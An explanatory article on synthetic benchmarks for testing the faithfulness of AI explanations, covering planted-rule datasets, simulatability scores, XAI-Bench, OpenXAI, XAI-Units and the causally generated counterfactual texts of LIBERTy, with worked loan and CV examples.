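# Counterfactual and rationale variants in synthetic explanation benchmarks

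## How a known rule lets an explanation be checked

A synthetic explanation benchmark tests explanations of AI decisions for which the researchers already know the real reasons. They choose a decision rule (the planted rule), build or train it into a model (the explained model), and compare explanations of the model's decisions with the rule. What the researchers know about the real cause of a decision is called the ground truth.

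Explanations of AI decisions take several forms. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the decision. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the image. A rationale is a reason stated in words, such as "the applicant's income is too low". Language models can write rationales for their own answers.

Nobody can mark an explanation of an ordinary neural network right or wrong, because the network computes its answer from millions of learned parameters and there is no list of its true reasons to compare with. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that even an odd-looking explanation can therefore be read two ways. If a heat map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the model may have relied on the grass, in which case the heat map is correct,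 or it may have relied on the dog, in which case the heat map is wrong. A heat map that neatly covers the dog is also ambiguous, since a faulty method could draw it for a model that relies on grass.

A model's correct answers do not show which explanation it uses. According to *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), several explanations may be compatible with correct answers, but the model uses only one of them.

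### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

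Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users work better with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the model more when the highlights look better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

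They also argue that we should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that always leaves something out, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method.

### What human annotations measure

One common way to score explanations is to compare them with evidence that people have marked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven datasets, including film reviews, clinical trial reports and factual claims with source texts, in which annotators had marked the passages that support the correct answer. ERASER uses "rationale" to mean such a passage, not a reason stated in words. One of its scores counts a model's passage as matching a human-marked one if the text they share is more than half of the text they cover together.

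DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with the passages annotators marked measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those passages. The annotators were justifying the answer, and the model may have reached the same answer from something no annotator would mark.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Because the researchers had trained this flaw into the classifier, they knew what a correct explanation had to reveal. An annotator looking for evidence of a wolf would mark the animal, so a heat map over the snow would score badly against that annotation even though it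 would be faithful to the classifier. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor before seeing explanations and 25 did afterwards.

ERASER also measures faithfulness separately by deleting text. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its original answer drops when the highlighted passages are removed from the full text. A large drop suggests that the passages mattered. Sufficiency measures how well the highlighted passages alone preserve the original prediction.

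In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied versions of these measures to passages marked by human annotators and found that the passages often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the annotator left an album's title out of the evidence about its release date, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, the annotator marked one personal attack in a comment but missed a second, so deleting the marked words hardly changed the prediction.

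The deletion measures can also mislead. One model in the study predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty highlight, which explains nothing, scored 0.971 for sufficiency.

### Planting the rule

When a dataset is built from a known rule, an explanation can be checked against that rule. According to the online catalogue of metrics from the German research centre DFKI, comparing an explanation with a dataset's ground truth tests faithfulness if the process that produced the data allows only one rationale, and plausibility if the ground truth comes from human judgement. The faithfulness test assumes, as the catalogue notes, that a model with accurate predictions follows the intended rationale, and this assumption needs to be checked.

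Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show one way to check whether a model has learned a known rule. They invented marker words that appeared nowhere in the original texts, inserted them into copies of real examples such as film reviews, and labeled the copies according to the markers. Under one rule, the label was 0 if the first marker came before the second, and 1 if the order was reversed. The added copies made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers then trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and tested both on examples in which only the markers predicted the label. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, no better than chance.

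The comparison shows that the markers are needed to get the labels right and that the trained model uses them, but it does not show how the model combines them internally. XAI-Units, a benchmark with handcrafted models, directly addresses whether ground truth is a property of the data or of the model.

### Two kinds of variant

With a known rule in place, researchers can vary the input or the stated reason.

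Researchers vary the input by making a counterfactual, a copy of the original with one thing deliberately changed, while keeping the explanation the same. If the explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict which changes alter the decision. Changing one field on a form is easy, but changing one fact in a running text can change others too. For this reason, a benchmark such as LIBERTy generates its texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that define how each variable depends on its causes and on random noise.

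Benchmark designers create rationale variants by keeping the input and answer fixed and attaching several different rationales, at least one of which they know to be true or false of the model. A distractor rationale is a variant that cites factors the planted rule does not use. These variants test the scoring method as well as the explanation, because a measure that cannot rank the true rationale above a distractor is not measuring faithfulness.

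DFKI lists "meaningful counterfactuals or rationale variants" among the advantages of synthetic data, and credits Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bamboo forests, producing 100,000 images, and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the dog in the same image more weight for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. This is an early, looser form of the idea, in which changing the model changes both the real reason and the answer.

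### A loan rule worked through

Suppose researchers train a model to decide loan applications by one rule: approve if income is above 50 (in thousands) and there are no late payments. The form also gives the applicant's city, which the rule ignores. An applicant with an income of 60 and no late payments lives in North, and the model approves the loan. Three rationales fit:

- A: "income above 50 and no late payments"
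- B: "lives in North"
- C: "income above 50"

All three are true of the applicant, and this one application doesn't show which of them accounts for the decision. The researchers planted the rule, so they know that A is the full reason, B is a distractor and C is half the reason.

They now change the application in four ways, one field at a time. An observer with a rationale treats it as the model's whole rule and predicts approval when the condition holds and denial otherwise. An observer without one assumes the answer stays the same.

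| Change to the application | Model's decision | Prediction from A | Prediction from B | Prediction from C | No rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 | deny | deny | approve (wrong) | deny | approve (wrong) |
| One late payment | deny | deny | approve (wrong) | approve (wrong) | approve (wrong) |
| City South | approve | approve | deny (wrong) | approve | approve |
| Income 70 | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
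| **Correct predictions** | | **4 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

The observer with rationale B, which is false, does worse than the observer with no rationale. The observer with B learns nothing from it about income or late payments, and wrongly expects that the applicant would lose the loan by moving to South.

The choice of changes matters as much as the rationale. If the researchers had varied only income, B would have scored 1 of 2, the same as with no rationale, and would have looked useless instead of harmful. A and C would each have scored 2 of 2, because only an applicant with an income above 50 and a late payment distinguishes them.

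Rationales with the same score can also contain different mistakes. A fourth rationale, "income above 50, no late payments and lives in North", would get 3 of 4, the same as C, but it adds a false factor, while C omits a real one. Comparing both with the planted rule makes this difference visible.

Changing one feature at a time can also fail to distinguish the planted rule from a different one. For example, a model might deny a loan when exactly one of the two conditions fails but approve it when both fail. This rule gives the same decisions as the planted rule on all four changed applications. To tell them apart, the researchers would need an applicant who fails both conditions, with an income of 40 and a late payment. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise earlier tests for varying a single concept at a time, and use counterfactual inputs that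 differ from the original in up to two features.

### Simulatability and the baseline

The table is a small simulatability test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their counterfactual version of the test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered copy of the input. Counterfactual simulatability measures how much the explanation helps with that prediction.

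*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) scores an explanation by its precision, the share of counterfactual inputs on which the observer's prediction matches the model's output. It leaves out any input for which the explanation implies no answer, which affects the scores. Read strictly, "lives in North" implies nothing about an applicant in South, so B would score 1 of 3. A, read only as a sufficient reason for approval, would score 2 of 2, and C would score 2 of 3. The ranking stays the same, but A's perfect score now rests on two predictions. Hase and Bansal instead require a prediction for every input, so that very narrow explanations gain no advantage.

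Precision alone does not show what the explanation contributed. For that, researchers need a baseline, meaning the accuracy of an observer who lacks the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) obtains it by having the same observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The simulatability gain is the difference:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

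In the loan example the baseline is 0.50. A has a gain of 0.50, C has 0.25 and B has −0.25. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the most that any explanation could have added:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

This gives 1 for A, 0.5 for C and −0.5 for B. A value of 1 means the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled the observer.

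Negative normalised gains occur outside toy examples. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Every model had a positive normalised gain when averaged over seven datasets, from 11.0% to 36.5%, but the gain for Google's Gemma 3 12B was −30.4% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Chen and colleagues deliberately produced misleading explanations by making a model justify the yes-or-no answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the roughly 50% that tossing a coin would give.

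In studies of human observers, Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.012 between the precision and plausibility of explanations, and Hase and Bansal found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Both results support treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties.

The baseline in the loan example is simpler than a real one because real observers bring their own knowledge. Anyone familiar with lending would expect a low income or a late payment to lead to denial. They could score 4 of 4 with no rationale, so A's gain would be zero even though A is exactly right.

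Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a version of this problem when language models replaced human observers. They balanced the test so that the explained model was right on half the inputs. An observer that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. With no examples or explanations, the observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the explained model's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed little.

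Replacing the class names with neutral labels did not solve the problem, because an "explanation" that only revealed which label stood for which class then beat every real method in the test. A benchmark with a planted rule should therefore use a rule that the observer could not have guessed.

Random variation in the model's answers also limits the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as conclusive, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounted for some, but not most, of the shortfall.

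Even a perfect score does not prove that a rationale is faithful. If every applicant in the test who met the loan rule lived in North, and everyone else lived in South, a rationale that cites city would predict decisions as well as one that cites the rule. Counterfactual inputs drawn from real records can contain such coincidences. Researchers who planted the rule know that city is irrelevant, so they can write an application from South that meets the rule, for which the city rationale would predict the wrong decision.

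## XAI-Units: feature attributions checked against handcrafted models

In early benchmarks for feature attributions, researchers sampled numerical tables from a known distribution and computed the labels with a rule they chose. They then trained an ordinary model to learn the rule from this data and scored explanations of that model.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a suite of this kind. In its main experiments, the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and one setting controls how strongly each pair of features correlates. In the simplest label rule, five features have weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the last does not affect the label. Explanations generally became less faithful as the correlation rose. One of the methods tested, LIME, fits a simple linear model to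 the explained model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Its score fell by as much as 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated.

### Two rules with the same accuracy

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *OpenXAI*, a later benchmark, that this design is flawed because it assumes the trained model follows the data's rule.

Suppose a bank approves a loan when the applicant's income is high. In the training data, everyone with a high income also has a high credit limit, and everyone else has a low one. One model learns to use income and another the credit limit.

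| Applicant | Bank's rule | Income model | Credit-limit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high limit | approve | approve | approve |
| Low income, low limit | deny | deny | deny |
| High income, low limit (not in the data) | approve | approve | deny |

Both models are 100% accurate on the data. An attribution that assigns all importance to the credit limit is faithful to the second model, but a benchmark that scores attributions against the bank's rule counts it as wrong. The same benchmark gives a full score to an attribution that names income, which the second model ignores.

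*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes a dataset of networks in which the official explanation for certain labels was a small "house" pattern of linked points. For several types of point, the simpler square and triangle patterns also led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, so a model could do well without using the whole house.

XAI-Bench is less exposed to this problem than its critics suggest, because it computes its reference scores from the trained model rather than the label rule. Correlation still affects these scores in another way, because they are Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its effect on the model's expected output as the features become known one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

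Take the credit-limit model and an applicant with a high income and a high limit, and let 1 stand for approval and 0 for denial. If half of all applicants have high limits, the expected output is 0.5 before anything is known and 1 once the limit is known. When only the income is known, the expected output depends on how the researchers fill in the missing limit:

- If they draw it from all applicants, the expected output stays at 0.5. Income gets a Shapley value of 0 and the limit gets 0.5.
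- If they draw it from applicants with the same income, the expected output rises to 1. Income and the limit get 0.25 each.

The second method gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. Liu and colleagues describe the first method as "true to the model" and the second as "true to the data", and recommend the first for explaining why a model denied a loan. XAI-Bench offers both methods, but its formal definition of the reference scores uses the second. For this reason, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats Shapley values as a family of definitions.

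OpenXAI tries to remove the flaw by removing the correlation. Its data generator places data points in well-separated clusters and makes the features within each cluster independent, so that none can stand in for another. In each cluster, a different random subset of features determines the label. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model must follow these rules, since any model that used other features could be improved by switching to the right ones.

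The trained models were not the most accurate possible. On the synthetic data, a neural network reached 90.32% accuracy and a logistic regression 81.76%. Logistic regression applies one set of weights to every input, so it could not have followed a different rule in each cluster.

OpenXAI's published ground-truth scores compare attributions with the logistic regression's own coefficients. This ties the ground truth to the model but favours methods that report slopes, meaning how fast the output changes with each feature. On a dataset of home-equity loans, three such methods had to score 1.000 because a logistic regression's slopes are proportional to its coefficients. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.195 for picking out the top features, against 0.149 for random guesses. SHAP's attributions also depend on each feature's value, so its low score does not show that it misdescribed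 the model.

The older design is still in use. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) treats XAI-Bench's data as having known feature importances. Moustafa (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, trained a standard model on each of 4,082 synthetic datasets and kept 11, from the one the model learned worst to the one it learned best. Moustafa treats the data's rules as the correct explanations for all 11, although a model that predicts badly has probably not learned those rules.

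### Setting the weights by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by skipping training. They pair each synthetic table with a small neural network whose weights they set by hand to compute the planted rule exactly. The name comes from unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small piece of behaviour.

The simplest network computes a weighted sum:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

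Lee and colleagues find a feature's correct attribution by setting the feature to zero and recording how much the output falls. With weights of 3 and −1 and inputs of 2 and 5, the output is 6 − 5 = 1. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 1 to −5, so its correct attribution is 6. The correct attribution for the second input is −5.

Lee and colleagues tested seven attribution methods. InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the network's gradients or activations. ShapleyValueSampling, KernelSHAP and two versions of LIME alter the inputs and measure the change in output. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary network on each dataset and scored its explanations against the same planted rule.

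The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions (lower is better) over five trials, with the handcrafted network first and the trained one second.

| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.175 / 0.061 |
| InputXGradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
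| ShapleyValueSampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.090 / 0.093 | 0.092 / 0.113 |
| Network's own prediction error | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.032 | 0.000 / 0.160 |

### The interaction and conflict tests

In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature c decides which weight applies to a continuous feature x. For example, salary might count differently in a credit score for older and younger clients. Each pair of features contributes:

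w₁x if c = 0, or w₂x if c = 1

Let w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, so the output is 6. Lee and colleagues set x to zero first, which lowers the output to 0, so x gets an attribution of 6. Then setting c to zero changes nothing, so c gets 0. The three methods that work from the network's internals matched these attributions exactly.

However, the answers depend on which input is set to zero first. Setting c to zero first would lower the output from 6 to 2, so c would get 4 and x would get the remaining 2. Shapley values average the two orders and give 4 to x and 2 to c. Even an exact Shapley calculation would therefore fail this test, so the 0.073 for ShapleyValueSampling is not evidence that it misdescribed the network.

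In the conflict test, c cancels x. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which usually suggests that a patient is at lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. The planted rule amounts to:

output = the sum of wᵢxᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

With w = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 0. This time Lee and colleagues set c to zero first. The output rises to 6, so c gets an attribution of −6. Setting x to zero then brings the output back to 0, so x gets 6.

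The three methods that had passed the interaction test gave both features zero, because the cancellation pushes neurons to a point where their slopes are zero. A doctor who saw this explanation would not learn that the drug had cancelled out the temperature reading. ShapleyValueSampling did best. An exact Shapley calculation gives 3 to x and −3 to c, again because it averages the two orders, but this at least shows the conflict. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but its error was far higher, at 0.470, so most of that error must come from poor estimation.

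In another test, using zero as the reference point works against the test's purpose. The test covers features for which zero is itself informative, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give such a feature a non-zero score. But under their formula, setting a feature to zero when it is already zero changes nothing, so its correct score is zero. Six of the seven methods had errors of 0.004 or less on the handcrafted network, which shows that they match the formula but not that they meet the stated aim.

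The handcrafted networks were most useful for finding a software error. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should receive zero attribution. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while every other method had an error of 0.000. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. Correcting this reduced the error to 0.000. The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained network, so a benchmark with only trained models would probably not have revealed the fault.

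### Are handcrafted networks too artificial?

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method may perform differently on real networks than on handcrafted ones. They reply that only a handcrafted network is guaranteed to follow the planted rule, that their tests model situations found in practice, and that they supply trained networks for comparison.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which a trained model's decision boundary disagrees with the importance scores taken from the data. A handcrafted network rules out that mismatch.

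*Hidden conflicts in neural networks and their implications for explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the second reply some support, reporting that conflicts between features arise naturally during training. But a trained network may handle a conflict differently from a handcrafted one. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted conflict network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer slopes vanish. If so, the handcrafted test makes a real weakness look worse than it is in trained networks.

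The trained networks in the third reply have the original flaw, because Lee and colleagues still score explanations of these networks against the planted rule. The trained conflict network had a prediction error of 0.160, so it had not learned the rule exactly. The same gap between planted and learned rules affects later work on whether language models can report their own preferences.

XAI-Units also includes a test with language models. Nobody can build these by hand, so Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in a prompt. Both versions did so every time, but a method that removes words one at a time scored 0.078 for attributing the reply to the trigger word in one version and 1.000 in the other, which had been trained more aggressively. The five methods tested ranked in the same order for both versions,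 so rankings may carry over between networks better than scores do.

### Measuring the trained model instead

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti accept that the model will learn its own rule, and they measure what it learned. They criticise earlier tabular-data benchmarks, including XAI-Bench and OpenXAI, for defining the ground truth independently of the model, and often for all inputs at once instead of for each decision. They argue that other designs work only with particular explanation methods.

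Their ground truth comes from changing part of an input and recording the effect on the trained model:

importance of a part = output for the original input − output with that part changed

The approach extends FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of artificial birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so that the model does not react to an edited bird just because it looks unfamiliar. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each outline into a time series by measuring its distance from a central point. For tables, they used three features with values in steps of 0.01 and lowered one feature by one step at a time.

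The ground truth no longer requires an accurate model, because the measured effects describe what the model does even when it predicts poorly. The time-series model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of only 0.63, so the rule behind the data would be a poor guide to its decisions.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine attribution methods, though not all on every kind of data. Their main score measures the overlap between an explanation and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. On silhouettes, the best methods reached only 0.380. A second measure, which checks whether a method ranks relevant pixels above others, reversed the order. LIME had the lowest overlap (0.293) but the best ranking score (0.932). On time series, the best overlap was 0.522, from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the input. On tables, the Gradient method, which reports the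 size of each slope, scored 0.980, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.642 and LIME 0.560.

XAI-Units concludes that no method was consistently faithful. Its result for tables should be read more cautiously, because the effect of lowering a feature by 0.01 is almost the same as a slope. This gave the Gradient method, which measures slopes, a large advantage.

For example, suppose a model outputs 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. A small change in a affects the output three times as much as the same change in b, so the ground truth assigns 75% of the importance to a. But compared with zero, a contributes 0.3 to the output and b contributes 0.9, so a method that uses zero as its reference assigns only 25% to a. Both describe the model correctly, but their overlap is 0.5. Under XAI-Units' definition, the zero-reference attribution would count as fully correct and the other as wrong.

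## LIBERTy: counterfactual texts generated from a causal model

Counterfactual inputs are harder to write for text than for tables. If researchers add a master's degree to a job applicant's CV, it is not obvious whether her work history and certificates should change too.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and had crowdworkers rewrite each one as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the original reviews.

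CEBaB tests explanations based on concepts that people recognise in a text, such as food quality, rather than on individual words. An explanation method estimates how much a model's star rating for a review would change if the food had been bad. Abraham and colleagues compare this estimate with the actual change when the model rates a version of the review rewritten to say the food was bad. Most of the methods they tested did no better than a simple baseline, which replaces the rewritten review with another diner's review that has the desired food, service, ambiance and noise ratings.

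The observed change is exact for those two texts, but the rewritten text may not be the right comparison. The causal effect of bad food depends on the review the same diner would have written after a bad meal, which nobody can observe. That review might have been longer, angrier and harsher about the waiter. The crowdworkers had instructions to keep everything else constant, so their versions leave out such consequences. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a true counterfactual requires complete knowledge of the process that produced the text, which nobody has for real reviews.

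Editors can also change things by accident. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE*, with GPT-4o as the editor and a reward model (a model that scores the quality of text) as the model being explained. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review started with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel.

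The remedy is to have GPT-4o edit the text back, then compare the two edited versions, both free of typos. In the same example, both versions scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The correction assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the concept.

### A causal model that ends in a text

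Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, got around the unknown process by writing one themselves. Each LIBERTy dataset comes from a structural causal model whose last step is GPT-4o writing a text. There are three datasets:

- personal statements from CVs, from which the explained model predicts how strong the applicant is
- interviews with nurses, from which it predicts the risk of workplace violence
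- forum posts about symptoms, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza

The first part of a structural causal model is a graph showing which concepts affect which. In the CV dataset, race, gender and age affect education. Education affects socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates. The applicant's quality depends on education, work experience, volunteering and certificates, so gender affects quality only through education.

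Every concept has a numerical code and an equation. For education, the codes run from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and the equation is:

education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise

The result is rounded and kept between 0 and 3. The noise is a random number from a bell curve and stands for everything about the applicant that the graph leaves out. Toker and colleagues took inspiration from US labour statistics but do not claim that the equations describe the real causes of a person's education.

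Each text also draws on a template and a persona for variation, because a random number cannot supply the details of a life story. The template is an outline taken from a real personal statement, and the persona is a short invented background, such as why the applicant chose the job. GPT-4o writes the statement from the applicant's details, the template and the persona. It runs at temperature zero, a setting meant to make it choose the most likely next word every time, so without templates and personas it would produce only one text for each combination of concept values.

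### One CV in three steps

Judea Pearl defined a counterfactual as the result of working out the noise behind the original case, changing one variable, and recomputing whatever depends on it. One of LIBERTy's published CVs describes a 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She has a high-school education, nine years of experience and low socioeconomic status, with no volunteering or certificates listed. A counterfactual version could show what her CV would look like if she had a master's degree.

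**Fixing the noise.** With real data, researchers would have to infer the noise, but Toker and colleagues recorded it, along with the persona and template, when they generated the CV. The noise values below are invented to fit her record, but the equations are LIBERTy's.

LIBERTy changes the concept by setting education to 2 (master's), overriding its equation. Her race, gender and age stay the same because education does not affect them.

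**Propagate and regenerate.** They recompute the concepts that depend on education, using the same noise. Her age group has the code 1.

| Concept | Equation | Noise | With high school (0) | With a master's (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.1 | 0.35: low | 1.25: medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.2 | 0.7: 6–10 years | 1.3: 6–10 years |
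| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.3 | −0.3: no | 0.4: no |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.25: no | 0.55: yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.4: not recommended | 1.3: potential hire |

GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the updated details, using the same persona and template. The result is a structural counterfactual, which differs from the original in education and also in socioeconomic status and certificates, because both depend on education in the causal model.

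LIBERTy therefore measures the total effect of education, including the part that comes through certificates. CEBaB's crowdworkers held the other concepts constant, which gives something closer to the direct effect. Both effects are legitimate to measure, but they can differ.

### Scoring an explanation

The individual causal concept effect is the change in the explained model's output:

effect = output for the counterfactual text − output for the original text

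The model outputs a probability for each class. The causal concept effect is a concept's effect on these probabilities, averaged over many texts, and it describes the model's general behaviour.

LIBERTy, like the framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, uses the model's measured response as the ground truth, so the ground truth is valid even for a model that has not learned the equations. One of the models explained in LIBERTy classified only 49% of CVs correctly.

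Toker and colleagues use two scores. One is the error distance, where lower is better. It averages three measures of the difference between the true and estimated effects: Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between them), cosine distance (which compares only their directions) and norm difference (which compares only their sizes).

Order-faithfulness is based on Gat and colleagues' condition that an explanation should rank one concept's effect above another's if and only if the true effect is larger. For two concepts, it is the share of classes for which the difference between their estimated effects has the same sign as the difference between their true effects. Higher scores are better, and random signs would agree about half the time.

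Suppose a CV model responds to a change in education and a change in volunteering as follows:

| Change in probability | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, true effect | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Education, estimate | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Volunteering, true effect | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Volunteering, estimate | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The estimate for education has the right direction but half the right size. Its cosine distance is 0, and its Euclidean distance and norm difference are both 0.255, so the three average 0.17. For volunteering, the three distances are 0.018, 0.255 and 0.252, which also average 0.17. The explanation's error distance is therefore 0.17.

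Order-faithfulness compares the signs of the education effect minus the volunteering effect. These differences are −0.30, +0.05 and +0.25 for the true effects, and +0.10, −0.15 and +0.05 for the estimates. Only the last pair has the same sign, so order-faithfulness is 1/3, or 0.33.

This explanation has a lower error than any method achieved on average in LIBERTy, yet it would lead a reader to think that volunteering matters more than education. An explanation that doubled every true effect would have a perfect order-faithfulness of 1 but an error above zero. Order-faithfulness is therefore useful for methods whose importance scores use their own scale.

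### Which methods did best

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on LIBERTy's texts, and gave the other two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) only instructions. Each test set contains 932 to 1,317 pairs of original and counterfactual texts, and the texts average over 300 words.

LIBERTy tests eight explanation methods. Five use matching, which searches existing texts for ones that have the desired concept value and otherwise resemble the original. The five differ in how they measure resemblance. In the table, the first two scores are for explanations of individual decisions, and the last is for rankings of concepts by overall importance.

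| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness, overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching with a sentence-similarity network | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching with a general language network | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
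| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Concept erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Concept attribution (ConceptSHAP) | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |

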